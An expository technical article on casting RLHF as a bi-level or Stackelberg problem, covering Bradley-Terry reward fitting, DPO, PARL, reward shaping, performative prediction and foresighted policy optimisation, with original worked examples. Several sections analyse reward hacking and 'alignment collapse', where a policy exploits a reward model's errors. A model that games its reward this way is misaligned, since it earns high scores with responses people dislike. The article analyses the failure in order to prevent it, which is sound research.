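# Bi-level and Stackelberg formulations of RLHF, and how they are reduced to single-level problems

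## Reward learning, policy training and two-level problems

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. Annotators read two responses to the same prompt and choose the better one. A separate reward model learns to predict their choices by giving each response a score, and the language model then learns to produce responses with high scores. These two learning problems depend on each other, because the reward model learns from responses the language model wrote and the language model learns from the reward model's scores.

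Engineers usually treat reward learning and policy training as separate problems and solve them in turn, holding one fixed while they work on the other. Some researchers instead combine them into a bi-level problem, which is an optimisation problem with a second optimisation problem among its constraints. *PARL* (Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues, 2023) describes its bi-level formulation as the first for RLHF. Economists call this structure a Stackelberg game, in which a leader commits to a move and a follower makes the best reply. Bi-level problems are hard to solve directly, so much of the research involves rewriting them as single-level problems.

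### Fitting a reward to comparisons

The policy π is the language model being trained. It has parameters θ, and π(y|x) is the probability that it answers prompt x with response y. The reference policy π_ref is a fixed starting model, usually one already trained by supervised fine-tuning (imitation of good example answers). The reward model r has parameters φ and assigns a number r(x,y) to a prompt and response.

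Annotators supply choices and the policy needs numbers, so something has to connect the two. The usual connection is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = σ( r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂) ), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

Two responses with equal rewards each win half the time, and a response that leads by 2 wins about 88% of the time. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, compare this to the Elo ratings of chess, where the difference between two players' points gives an estimate of the chance that one beats the other. To fit the reward model, engineers minimise the Bradley-Terry log-loss over the comparisons they have collected:

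L(φ) = −E[ log σ( r(x,y_w) − r(x,y_l) ) ]

Here y_w is the response the annotator chose and y_l is the one she rejected. The loss depends only on the difference between their rewards, so adding 5 to the score of every response to a prompt doesn't change any prediction. Comparisons therefore cannot determine the absolute level of a reward, and developers often shift the scores to average zero.

In a toy case, one prompt has two possible responses, A and B, and annotators prefer A 80% of the time. The Bradley-Terry model matches this rate exactly when σ(r_A − r_B) = 0.8, so r_A − r_B = ln(0.8/0.2) = ln 4, or about 1.386. We call this the true reward gap. At this gap, the average loss on a comparison of A with B is 0.500, against 0.693 (ln 2) for a reward model that scores the two equally. The average loss cannot go below 0.500, because no fixed pair of scores can predict which comparisons will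 go to B.

### The best policy for a given reward

With a reward model in hand, the second step trains the policy. Its target is the KL-regularised objective:

maximise over π: E[ r(x,y) ] − β · KL( π(·|x) ‖ π_ref(·|x) )

The expectation is over prompts and the responses that the policy produces. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is the average, over responses from π, of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)). It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as they differ more, and β > 0 sets the weight of this penalty. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for the penalty: the reward model is accurate only near the kind of responses it was trained on, and without the penalty the policy may collapse onto a few high-scoring answers. Because text consists of discrete tokens, engineers cannot directly differentiate through the sampled responses, so they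 usually use a reinforcement learning algorithm such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO).

The objective nevertheless has an exact solution on paper, and nearly everything about the single-level reductions goes back to it. Fix a prompt x. The quantity to maximise is

Σ_y π(y|x) · [ r(x,y) − β log( π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) ) ]

Dividing by −β turns this into a minimisation, and writing r/β as the logarithm of exp(r/β) brings everything under one logarithm:

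Σ_y π(y|x) · log( π(y|x) / [ π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) ] )

The expression in square brackets is nearly a probability distribution, except that it does not sum to one. Let Z(x) be its sum over all responses. Dividing the bracket by Z(x) gives a proper distribution:

π_r(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

In terms of π_r, the quantity to minimise is KL(π ‖ π_r) − log Z(x). The policy does not affect Z(x), and a KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when its two distributions are equal. So π_r is the unique optimum, and the maximum value of the objective is β log Z(x).

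In the toy case, suppose the reference policy produces A and B with probability 0.5 each, and let β = 1. If the reward model scores A higher than B by r, the optimal policy chooses A with probability 1/(1 + e^(−r)), which is 0.8 at the true gap of ln 4. With r_A = ln 4 and r_B = 0, the sum Z is 0.5·4 + 0.5·1 = 2.5, and the optimal policy achieves an objective value of ln 2.5, or 0.916. A policy that stays at 50/50 achieves 0.693. A policy that always answers A also achieves 0.693, because its reward is 1.386 and the penalty subtracts half of that.

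The optimal policy chooses A exactly as often as annotators prefer it only because of the numbers in this example. Rafailov and colleagues use β = 0.1 by default. With that value, the same gap would multiply the odds of A by 4 to the tenth power, a little over a million, so the optimal policy would answer B about once in a million tries.

The derivation requires that the policy be free to take any distribution over responses for each prompt, and that the reference policy give every response some probability. A neural network satisfies the first condition only approximately. π_r is also hard to compute, because Z(x) is a sum over every possible response to a prompt, and there are too many to enumerate.

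### Turning the formula around

Rafailov and colleagues got past this obstacle by reading the formula backwards. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(x,y) = β log( π_r(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) ) + β log Z(x)

Any reward can be written in terms of the policy that is optimal for it. The term β log Z(x) is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels in the Bradley-Terry model, which uses only the difference in reward between responses. In the toy case, the log-ratios are log(0.8/0.5) = 0.470 for A and log(0.2/0.5) = −0.916 for B. Their difference, 1.386, is the true reward gap, and computing it does not require Z.

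Rafailov and colleagues also prove that the substitution does not restrict which preferences or optimal policies can be represented. Two rewards are equivalent if they differ by an amount that depends only on the prompt. Equivalent rewards give the same predicted preferences and the same optimal policy, and each equivalence class contains exactly one reward of the form β log(π/π_ref).

Putting this form into the log-loss gives direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model:

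L_DPO(θ) = −E[ log σ( β log( π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x) ) − β log( π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x) ) ) ]

Each gradient step raises the probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one, and the step is larger when the policy's implied reward ranks the pair incorrectly. On the toy comparisons, the loss is lowest when π(A)/π(B) = 4, so DPO reaches the same 0.8 as the two-step method. In experiments on sentiment control, summarisation and dialogue, with models of up to 6 billion parameters, Rafailov and colleagues found DPO at least as good as PPO-based RLHF. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) lists simpler implementation and more stable training as its advantages.

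The expectation in the DPO loss is over a fixed dataset of response pairs. The responses are sampled once, typically from the reference policy, and labelled before training. The pairs stay the same however far the policy moves during training.

### Leaders and followers

The idea of optimising against somebody else's optimal reply comes from the economics of duopoly. Salas (2025), in *Introduction to Bilevel Optimization*, works through the original example. Two firms make the same good, and the price falls as their total output rises. In Cournot's 1838 model, each firm picks the best quantity given the other's, and the equilibrium is the pair of quantities that are best responses to each other. In 1934, Heinrich von Stackelberg changed one assumption so that one firm, the leader, picks its quantity knowing how the other, the follower, will respond. Suppose the price starts 12 above cost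 and drops by 1 with each unit sold. In Cournot's model, each firm makes 4 units and earns 16. In Stackelberg's, the leader makes 6 units and earns 18, while the follower makes 3 units and earns 9.

A two-by-two game from *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* (Conitzer, 2016) shows why the order of moves matters. In each cell of the table, the first number is the row player's payoff and the second is the column player's.

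| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| Down | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

If both players move simultaneously, the row player chooses Up, which gives her a higher payoff whatever the column player does. The column player anticipates this and chooses Left, so each gets 1. If the row player instead commits to Down before the column player moves, his best reply is Right, and she gets 2 while he gets 1. She gains by committing to a move she would never make in the simultaneous game. The outcome also depends on who leads. If the column player moves first, the row player answers any move with Up, so he chooses Left and each gets 1 again.

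Commitment requires that the leader cannot go back on her move and that the follower sees it. Conitzer points out that merely announcing Down would fail, because the row player would then want to switch to Up and get 3, and the column player would expect this. The row player can do even better by committing to a probability distribution. If she plays Down with probability just over one half, Right remains the column player's best reply and her expected payoff is just under 2.5. Committing to a distribution is relevant to language models because a policy is a distribution over responses.

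A bi-level problem is the general form of this setup. The leader chooses x to minimise F(x,y), subject to the constraint that the follower's choice y minimises f(x,y) for that x. The leader's problem is called the upper level and the follower's problem the lower level. A choice of y that is optimal for the follower given x is called a best response, and S(x) is the set of all best responses to x.

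When S(x) contains more than one element, the problem is ambiguous because it doesn't specify which optimal reply the follower will choose. Salas gives an example in which the leader minimises |x| + y while the follower picks y between 0 and 1 to minimise −xy. At x = 0 every y is equally good for the follower. An optimistic formulation assumes the reply that is best for the leader, y = 0, and the solution is then x = 0. A pessimistic formulation assumes the worst reply, y = 1, and there is then no solution, because the leader's cost falls towards 0 as x approaches zero from below but jumps to 1 at zero. If the policy is the follower in RLHF, the KL penalty removes the ambiguity, because π_r is the only optimum for a given reward.

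Pujara and Sinha (2025), in *A Review of Bilevel Optimization*, describe bi-level problems as NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm solves all of them in a reasonable time. A classical workaround is single-level reduction, which replaces the lower-level problem with something that characterises its solution. Pujara and Sinha list three candidates: the conditions that hold at the follower's optimum, the mapping from the leader's decision to the follower's best response, and the follower's best attainable value. For most bi-level problems, the last two are unknown functions. In RLHF they have formulas, π_r and β log Z(x), although evaluating the second still takes a lot of computation.

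Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, treats RLHF as a Stackelberg game in which the designer of the reward model is the leader and the policy optimiser is the follower. On this reading, reward hacking, where a policy earns high scores with responses that people dislike, is the follower's optimal reply to a badly chosen reward model. The policy can also be the leader, with the reward model refitted in reply.

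### The loop between reward and policy

RLHF is a candidate for a two-level formulation because its comparisons can depend on the policy being trained. In DPO the pairs are fixed, but when training continues over several rounds, annotators compare responses generated by the current policy, which was the best response to the previous reward model. So the reward parameters φ determine the policy, the policy determines which pairs annotators see, and the pairs determine the loss that engineers use to evaluate φ.

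Christiano and colleagues built a system of this kind in 2017 for simulated robots and Atari games. It ran three processes concurrently. One trained the policy on the current reward estimate, another sent human contractors pairs of short video clips of the policy's behaviour to compare, and a third refitted the reward model to all the comparisons so far. This is alternating RLHF. *SAIL* (Ding, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024) describes the same cycle, in outline, for language models that learn online.

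In one experiment, Christiano and colleagues trained the reward model only on comparisons from the beginning of training, using synthetic labels computed from each task's true score. The results were poor. In Pong, the policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, so rallies went on without end. They attribute the poor results to the policy's behaviour moving away from what the early comparisons covered, which left the reward model capturing only part of the true reward. This is good evidence that comparisons should keep pace with the policy. The experiment does not test whether alternation handles the dependence correctly, since alternation was the method that did well.

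The objection to alternating RLHF is narrower and concerns how the reward model is refitted. Engineers treat the preference pairs as given and look for the φ that best explains them. A different φ would have led to a different policy and hence to different pairs, but the derivative they use omits this effect. The full derivative, which includes it, is called the hypergradient. Chakraborty and colleagues write that existing RLHF "completely ignores" the dependence of the data on the policy. That is too strong for a procedure that collects fresh data every round, but it is accurate for each refitting step taken by itself. Alternating RLHF is closer to Cournot's duopoly than to Stackelberg's, because each side responds to what the other is currently doing and neither takes into account how the other will react.

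The effect of this omission depends on the reward model and the amount of data. If the model can represent the true reward and comparisons are plentiful, the log-loss is minimized at the true reward gap for every pair that appears, however often it appears. If the model is too simple or has too little data, fitting it trades off errors between pairs, and what it learns depends on how often each pair appears.

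In the toy case, suppose the policy draws two responses independently and annotators compare them. Only pairs with one A and one B give information about the reward gap. Under the 50/50 reference policy, 500 of every 1,000 pairs are mixed. This falls to 320 when the policy chooses A with probability 0.8, and would fall to about 20 at 0.99. But annotators still prefer A in 80% of the mixed pairs, so with enough comparisons, alternating RLHF estimates the gap as ln 4 in the first round, raises the probability of A to 0.8, and gets the same estimate in every later round.

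## Stating the problem with the reward model as leader

Unlike alternating RLHF, a two-level formulation accounts for how the choice of reward changes the comparisons. In the PARL framework of Chakraborty and colleagues, the leader is the engineer, who chooses a reward, and the follower is the policy, which is optimized for that reward. The engineer's score depends on what the optimal policy produces.

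### The PARL formulation

Chakraborty and colleagues wrote their framework for reinforcement learning in general, so their formulas concern trajectories (sequences of states and actions) where a language model would have responses. The general problem is:

maximise over φ: E[ U_φ(τ) ] + Z(φ), with trajectories τ drawn from the policy θ*(φ)
subject to: θ*(φ) maximises the expected discounted sum of r_φ

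U_φ(τ) is the mark that the designer gives a trajectory, and Z(φ) is an optional term in the reward parameters alone, such as a regulariser. RLHF is the special case where the policy produces two trajectories, an annotator picks one, and U_φ is the log-probability that the Bradley-Terry model gave to that pick. Ding and colleagues use the language-model version in *SAIL*:

minimise over φ: −E[ log σ( r_φ(x,y_w) − r_φ(x,y_l) ) ], with both responses drawn from π*_φ
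subject to: π*_φ maximises E[ r_φ(x,y) ] − β · KL( π ‖ π_ref )

The loss is still the Bradley-Terry log-loss, and only the source of the responses has changed. To evaluate one candidate φ exactly, an engineer would train a policy to optimality on r_φ, sample pairs of responses from it, have annotators compare them, and check how well r_φ predicts the annotators' choices. The general version has no KL term in its lower level, so Chakraborty and colleagues have to assume that each reward has a single optimal policy. For language models, the formula for π_r guarantees this.

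In the RLHF problem, the policy affects the upper-level objective only by determining which pairs are sampled. Once a pair and the annotator's choice are given, the log-loss depends only on φ. In most stochastic bi-level problems, the lower-level solution affects the loss on each example, while the examples stay the same. For instance, when an engineer tunes the strength of a regulariser to improve a network's validation performance, the lower level trains the network, which determines the loss on a fixed set of validation examples. Chakraborty and colleagues identify the dependence of the upper-level data on the lower-level solution as what separates their problem from the standard class. They cite only one earlier analysis of such problems, which was outside reinforcement learning.

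This difference makes rewards harder to compare than regularisers in practice. An engineer can compare two regularisers on the same validation set, but an exact comparison of two rewards requires training a policy on each and collecting a separate round of annotations for each policy.

### Other objectives for the leader

The general formulation also allows objectives for the reward other than predicting annotators' choices. Chakraborty and colleagues give examples in which the leader's objective depends on what the follower does. In one, a designer decides where to put a workbench so that a robot arm, which learns to carry parts to it, uses as little energy as possible. In another, a government sets tax rates to maximise social welfare, knowing that households will adjust their work and spending.

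Li, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Reward and Policy Jointly from Demonstration and Preference Improves Alignment*, add human-written example answers to the upper level. They choose the reward to maximise

w₁ · (log-likelihood of the demonstrations under π*_φ) + (log-likelihood of the preferences under r_φ)

where π*_φ is again the KL-regularised optimum and w₁ is a weight. Engineers normally use demonstrations only for supervised fine-tuning, before any reward model exists. Li and colleagues argue that demonstrations also carry information about what people prefer, and that using them to fit the reward helps most when one of the two kinds of data is scarce or poor.

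In the running example, suppose human writers give answer A in 90% of demonstrations while annotators prefer it in 80% of comparisons. If every example has equal weight, the best reward makes the policy give answer A 85% of the time.

Li and colleagues also show when the two levels can be solved one after the other. If w₁ is zero and the preference data are fixed, the upper level does not depend on the policy, so the engineer can fit the reward first and then train the policy, as in ordinary RLHF. A real two-level problem therefore needs an upper level that depends on the policy. This dependence can come from a loss that evaluates the policy on fixed demonstrations or, as in PARL's version of RLHF, from data that change with the policy.

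Benechehab, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *From Data to Rewards*, use no preferences, only a dataset of inputs and good outputs. One would normally train a model on such a dataset by maximum likelihood. They instead look for a reward that maximizes the dataset's likelihood under a model trained on that reward by reinforcement learning, with a bonus for randomness (entropy). They are motivated partly by evidence that reinforcement learning makes a model forget less than supervised fine-tuning does.

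Benechehab and colleagues solve a Gaussian case exactly. In one dimension, let the reward be −u times the squared distance between the model's output and the true one, and let c be the weight on entropy. The trained model then has variance c/(2u). Likelihood is highest when this equals the variance σ² of the data, so the best u is c/(2σ²), and the penalty on errors should be weaker when the data are noisier. Maximum likelihood would find the same model directly, so in this case any benefit has to come from how training proceeds. In a synthetic experiment, their method matched maximum likelihood on the final loss and reached the right mean and variance sooner.

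### Shaping the reward for the user

The most developed alternative makes the user's own utility the upper-level objective. In *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) start from a reward model r_U that already represents what the user wants. They find that r_U is usually not the best reward to train on, because the KL penalty passes on the biases of the reference policy.

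The paper's example is a political prompt with two possible answers. The reference policy gives a left-leaning answer 90% of the time and a neutral one 10% of the time. The user values the first at 1 and the second at 2, and the KL penalty weight β is 1. Training on these values raises the neutral answer's probability to 23%, for an expected utility of 1.23. Exaggerating the difference by training on rewards of 0 and 3 raises that probability to 69% and the leader's expected utility to 1.69.

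Without a limit she would exaggerate forever, so Wang and colleagues require every reward to lie between 0 and a bound B. They prove that the KL divergence from the reference policy is then at most of order B/β, which restricts how far the policy can go in exploiting errors in the reward. Within the bound, the best reward takes a simple form. Raising the reward of a response y a little changes the user's expected utility in proportion to

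π(y|x) · [ r_U(x,y) − (average utility of the policy's responses to x) ]

So the leader gains by raising the reward of any response with above-average utility and lowering the reward of any response below the average, until the rewards reach B and 0 respectively. The average itself depends on these rewards, so the threshold between the two groups must equal the average utility it produces. Wang and colleagues sample responses from the reference policy and search for the one threshold that satisfies this condition. In practice they use a smoothed version, because with a sharp threshold a tiny difference in quality can flip a reward from 0 to B.

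They tested the method with 8-billion-parameter Qwen and Llama models on two public preference datasets, keeping the models' weights fixed and using the reward to steer the choice of each next token. The shaped reward gave the highest average r_U in all six reported comparisons, beating the unshaped reward by 0.10 to 0.32. The unshaped reward had improved on the unsteered model by 0.15 to 2.11. GPT-4 rated the shaped version's outputs better than or tied with the unshaped version's 67% of the time on average. In an ablation on one dataset, a threshold at the plain average of the sampled rewards did worse than the self-consistent one (3.18 against 3.37 with one decoding method, 3.30 against 3.40 with the other).

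In the two-answer example, this is equivalent to using a smaller β, since a reward gap of 3 at β = 1 gives the same policy as the user's true gap of 1 at β = 1/3. Wang and colleagues argue that the equivalence doesn't hold in general, because their threshold depends on the prompt and so the effective strength of the reward does too. Their experiments partly support this, because they tuned β for the unshaped method and then used that value throughout.

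Shaping is an improvement only if the KL penalty is a safeguard and closeness to the reference policy has no value of its own. If we subtract the penalty from the user's utility, the shaped policy in the example scores 0.69 and the unshaped one 1.16. The same condition applies to the running example. With a bound of 3, this leader would give A a reward of 3 and B a reward of 0, and the policy would answer A 95% of the time.

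### Rewards as contracts

Garrido-Merchán treats reward design as part of mechanism design, the branch of economics that starts from the behaviour a designer wants and works back to rules that produce it. A reward function corresponds to a payment rule. Economists call a rule incentive compatible when nobody gains by gaming it, so on this reading a reward model open to reward hacking is not incentive compatible. The KL penalty resembles a limited-liability clause because it restricts how far the policy can move from the reference.

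Wang and colleagues draw a similar comparison with contract theory. The provider of the reward model is the principal who offers a contract, the language model is the agent, the response is the outcome, and the reward is the payment. In their version, the bound B corresponds to limited liability. They also note that in the usual theory an agent picks an action and nature determines how likely each outcome is, whereas a language model sets those probabilities directly.

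Potential-based shaping adds the change in some function of the state to the reward at every step, which leaves the optimal policy unchanged. Garrido-Merchán interprets it as changing the contract without affecting the agent's best reply. This makes it safe, but of little use to a leader who wants a different reply. Gupta, Chandak and colleagues (2023) show in *Behavior Alignment via Reward Function Optimization* that shaping also leaves the expected policy gradient unchanged and can make estimates of that gradient noisier.

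The principal in a contract, the government that sets taxes and the user in Wang's model all have a stake in the work the follower does. In the log-loss version of PARL, the leader is instead scored on how accurately it predicts annotators' choices, and it also influences, through the policy, which comparisons they make. It therefore has an incentive to steer the policy toward comparisons that are easy to predict.

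### What minimising the log-loss does

The running example is small enough to check whether this happens. Let q be the probability that the policy answers A. As before, q = σ(r_A − r_B), so choosing a reward gap is the same as choosing q. The policy draws two responses independently. With probability q² + (1−q)² they are identical, their rewards are equal, and the loss is ln 2 whichever copy the annotator picks. Otherwise the pair contains one A and one B, and annotators prefer A 80% of the time. The leader's loss is therefore

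L(q) = [q² + (1−q)²] · ln 2 + 2q(1−q) · [ −0.8 ln q − 0.2 ln(1−q) ]

The figures below are an original calculation from this formula and do not come from any of the papers.

| q | Reward gap | Share of mixed pairs | Loss on a mixed pair | Loss over all pairs | Loss if identical pairs count as zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | −4.60 | 2% | 3.686 | 0.752 | 0.073 |
| 0.50 | 0 | 50% | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.347 |
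| 0.72 | 0.94 | 40% | 0.517 | 0.622 | 0.209 |
| 0.80 | 1.39 | 32% | 0.500 | 0.631 | 0.160 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 2% | 0.929 | 0.698 | 0.018 |

The true reward gap of 1.39 gives q = 0.8 and a loss of 0.631. The loss is lowest near q = 0.72, where it is 0.622, so the exact solution to the leader's problem has a reward gap of only about 0.95. This smaller gap makes predictions on mixed pairs slightly worse, but it raises the share of mixed pairs from 32% to 40%. The loss falls overall because mixed pairs are easier to predict than identical pairs, whose labels are random.

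The same reasoning applies to figures other than 80%. The loss on mixed pairs is at its minimum at the true gap, and therefore flat, so a small departure barely raises it. But that departure changes the mix of pairs roughly in proportion to its size. Moving away from the true gap will therefore generally lower the overall loss whenever some pairs are easier to predict than others and the reward can alter their shares.

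The size and even the direction of the error depend on what happens to identical pairs. An engineer might discard them because they carry no information. If she still divides the loss by the total number of pairs, she in effect gives the discarded pairs a loss of zero, as in the last column. The leader can then lower the loss by making identical pairs more common. The loss falls towards zero as the policy collapses onto either A or B, even though annotators usually reject B. Even at q = 0.01, the loss is less than half its value at the true reward.

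In this example, averaging only over pairs of distinct responses removes the problem. With two possible responses, only one kind of pair has distinct responses, so the policy cannot change the mix of pairs, and the best q is again 0.8.

With three responses, this repair fails. Suppose annotators prefer A to B 80% of the time and B to C 80% of the time. The Bradley-Terry model then implies that they prefer A to C 94% of the time, which makes A against C the easiest comparison to predict. Keep β = 1 and let the reference policy choose each response a third of the time. Under the true reward, the policy answers A, B and C with probabilities 76%, 19% and 5%, and the average loss over distinct pairs is 0.448. If the leader instead gives B, the second-best response, a very low reward, B disappears from the comparisons, nearly every remaining distinct pair is A against C, and the loss approaches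 0.224. The policy then answers A 94% of the time and C, the worst response, 6% of the time, up from 5%. Its score on the true KL-regularised objective, with C's reward set to zero, falls from 1.95 to 1.73.

The first version of the problem matters little in practice because two long responses from a language model are rarely identical. The three-response version requires only that some comparisons be closer than others, which is true of almost any set of prompts.

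### Stable points and optimal points

The same situation arises whenever a prediction changes what it predicts. A bank that forecasts a high risk of default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) studied such cases in *Performative Prediction* and defined two solutions. D(φ) denotes the data that appear when model φ is in use, and L(φ; D) denotes the loss of φ on data D.

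φ is stable if it minimises L( · ; D(φ) ), with the data held fixed
φ is optimal if it minimises L( φ ; D(φ) ), with the data changing along with φ

A stable model has the lowest loss on the data that it brings about, so retraining on those data doesn't change it. An optimal model has the lowest loss of any model when each is evaluated on the data that it brings about. Alternating RLHF retrains repeatedly and so searches for a stable model, while PARL searches for an optimal one.

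In the running example, the stable point is the true reward gap. The optimal point understates that gap and is optimal only in the sense that it has the lowest log-loss. Alternating RLHF finds the true reward here because it ignores its own effect on the data. This weakens the argument that alternation must be wrong because it omits part of the derivative. The omitted part does belong to the derivative of this objective, but following it leads away from the true reward.

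### When the reward model cannot fit the preferences

The best defence of the two-level formulation is that the example is too easy a test of alternation, because its reward model can represent the true reward exactly. Real reward models are misspecified, meaning that no setting of their parameters reproduces everybody's preferences. Under misspecification, a stable point can be a poor solution.

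A second original calculation shows how. Suppose a prompt has a short, a medium and a long answer, with true rewards 2, 0 and 3. The reward model can score answers only by length, as −φ, 0 and φ. Let β be 0.25, and suppose the reference policy gives the short and medium answers 49% of the time each and the long one 2% of the time. In the first round, nearly all pairs of different answers compare short with medium. Annotators mostly prefer short, so the fitted φ is about −1.4. The next policy gives the short answer more than 99% of the time. The second fit gives φ close to −2, and φ stays there because annotators almost never see the long answer again.

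Another stable point lies at φ = 3, where the policy almost always gives the long answer. Its true KL-regularised value is higher (2.02 against 1.82), but alternation from this starting point never reaches it. A leader who compared the two rewards by the policies they produce would choose φ = 3. The log-loss over distinct pairs is also lower there (0.19 against 0.37), because annotators agree more about long against medium than about short against medium. But a leader who improved φ by small steps from −2 could still get stuck at −2, so stating the problem at two levels does not guarantee reaching the better answer.

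This defence works best when the upper level measures how good the policy is. In the original two-response example, a leader that maximises the true KL-regularised objective has no incentive to distort anything, so it chooses the true gap and q = 0.8. Gupta and colleagues use this kind of upper level for reinforcement learning with hand-written auxiliary rewards. A designer trusts her primary reward, such as a point for reaching a goal, but it is too sparse to learn from easily, so she adds an auxiliary reward that may be misleading. The lower level trains on a weighted combination of the two, and the upper level adjusts the weights according to the resulting policy's return on the primary reward alone. If the auxiliary reward does harm, the upper level can set its weight to zero.

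RLHF has no primary reward, so engineers fit a reward model. Wang and colleagues use a learned reward model as their r_U, so any errors in that model pass into the upper level. The log-loss instead needs only annotators' choices between pairs of responses.

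## Stating the problem with the policy as leader

The players can also move in the opposite order. The policy commits first, annotators judge its responses, and engineers refit the reward model to those judgements. The policy then receives the score that the refitted model gives it:

maximise over θ: E[ r_φ*(θ)(x,y) ] − β · KL( π_θ ‖ π_ref ), with responses drawn from π_θ
subject to: φ*(θ) minimises the reward model's loss on data from π_θ

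When the policy leads, engineers choose a policy knowing which reward model it will produce. This reverses the roles in the formulation where the reward model leads.

*STA-RLHF* (Makar-Limanov et al., 2024) introduced the formulation with the policy as leader and the reward model as follower. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) describes STA-RLHF's method as a heuristic with nested gradients, which does not derive a formula for how the policy changes the refitted reward model. Gauthier et al. derive that formula. They consider the policy the natural leader because engineers often train the reward model almost to convergence on the policy's latest outputs between policy updates.

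### The steering term

Let J(θ,φ) be the KL-regularised objective of policy θ under reward model φ. The leader maximises F(θ) = J(θ, φ*(θ)), so θ matters both directly and through φ*. The chain rule gives one term for each:

∇F(θ) = ∇_θ J(θ,φ*) + (dφ*/dθ)ᵀ · ∇_φ J(θ,φ*)

The first term is the ordinary policy gradient, which PPO and similar algorithms estimate while holding the reward model fixed. The second, the steering term, measures how the policy's score changes because its new responses lead to a different reward model.

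The unknown part is dφ*/dθ. At the follower's optimum, the gradient of the reward model's loss L with respect to φ is zero, and it must stay zero as θ changes. Differentiating this condition gives

dφ*/dθ = −H⁻¹ · ∂(∇_φ L)/∂θ

where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of L with respect to φ. The policy affects L only by making some responses more likely and others less so. The derivative can therefore be written as an average over the policy's own responses:

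dφ*/dθ = E[ I(x,y) · ∇_θ log π_θ(y|x)ᵀ ], where I(x,y) = −H⁻¹ ∇_φ ℓ(x,y;φ*)

ℓ is the loss on one example, and I is that example's influence function, an idea from robust statistics. The influence function gives the rate at which the fitted parameters change when we add a little weight to the example. Suppose a reward model is a single number, fitted by squared error to ratings that average 5. A response rated 7 has an influence of 2, because adding weight ε to it raises the fitted number by about 2ε.

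Substituting this into the steering term shows that it is also a policy gradient, with a different reward. Let g be the average of ∇_φ r over the policy's responses. The whole gradient ∇F is then what an ordinary policy gradient would be, KL penalty included, if each response earned the effective reward

r̃(x,y) = r_φ*(x,y) + g · I(x,y)

The added part is how much producing this response more often would raise the policy's average score after retraining. With the single-number reward model, every response scores 5, so an ordinary policy gradient provides no learning signal. Because g is 1, the steering term changes the effective reward to 5 + 2 = 7 for a response rated 7 and to 5 − 1 = 4 for one rated 4, which recovers the true ratings.

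Gauthier and colleagues derive these results first for individual ratings and then for comparisons. For comparisons, a pair's influence is proportional to the reward model's overconfidence, which is the preference probability it predicts minus the true one. If the model predicts every pair correctly, all influences are zero and the steering term vanishes. This happens in the running example, where the reward model matches the 80% preference for A exactly. A leading policy would therefore answer A 80% of the time, as in alternating RLHF, while a leading reward model that minimised the log-loss over all pairs would give 72%.

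Making the policy the leader can therefore change the solution only when the reward model gets some preferences wrong, because it has too little capacity or because a regulariser stops it from fitting them.

### Alignment collapse

Alternating RLHF leaves out the steering term. Gauthier and colleagues argue that this omission causes "alignment collapse", in which the policy exploits the reward model's errors and retraining on the results does not fix the problem. They split the learned reward into the true utility and an error. Following the policy gradient of the sum moves the policy towards responses that people like, but also towards responses that the reward model scores too highly. Retraining may correct the error on those responses, but by then the policy has moved to others that the data barely cover.

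The alternating process provably goes wrong in one idealised case, where an action is a point in space and the reward is linear in the action. Each round, the policy jumps to the exact optimum for the current reward, and engineers then update the reward model with one gradient step on that single action. Each update only rescales the reward model's weights, so every action lies on the line through the initial weights. The process converges to a point beyond the best one on that line, and the line almost certainly misses the human ideal. Since the policy never tries an action off the line, a lack of exploration explains this result about as well as a lack of foresight does.

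### Foresighted policy optimisation

The proposed remedy, foresighted policy optimisation (FPO), adds γ times the steering reward g · I(x,y) to the policy's objective. Setting γ = 1 gives the full effective reward. Computing the steering reward exactly requires inverting the Hessian, which is infeasible for a large model, so FPO replaces the Hessian with the identity matrix, the average gradient g with the reward gradient of the response in question, and the fully retrained reward model with the current one.

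The result matches TracIn, a method that Garima and colleagues published in 2020 for tracing a model's predictions back to its training examples. TracIn estimates an example's influence from the effect of a single gradient step. With squared error, the correction becomes

−( r_φ(x,y) − U(x,y) ) · ‖∇_φ r_φ(x,y)‖²

where U is the true utility. This lowers the reward of responses that the model overrates and raises the reward of those it underrates. The exact steering term does not always do so. Its sign also depends on whether refitting to this response moves the policy's average score in the same direction as the score of the response itself. Replacing g therefore does more than save computation, since it turns a term that could reward manipulation into one that always opposes error.

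This "relaxed" correction also requires U, which engineers don't know. Gauthier and colleagues therefore propose a "lookahead" version, which estimates the error from the change in a response's score between two successive versions of the reward model. If retraining has just lowered the score, the old score was probably too high. For comparisons, the lookahead version uses the change in the difference between two scores.

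### Testing foresight with a known utility

Two of their experiments use invented utilities, so the true utility is known. In the simpler one, an action has 50 coordinates, of which three matter to people. Utility peaks at 10 when those three coordinates equal 2 and the rest are zero. The reward model is linear, so it cannot represent a peak. Over 300 rounds, the ordinary policy put more and more into the 47 irrelevant coordinates and its true utility fell, while the FPO policy ended close to the ideal.

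The FPO policy had an advantage, however, because its correction contained the true utility U. In this experiment γ was 0.1 and the squared gradient was the squared length of the action, which is 12 at the ideal. There the correction subtracts 1.2 times the error, r − U, from the learned reward r, leaving 1.2 U − 0.2 r. Near the ideal, the policy was in effect maximizing the true utility, with a small negative weight on the learned reward. Such a policy would be expected to beat one that uses only the learned reward.

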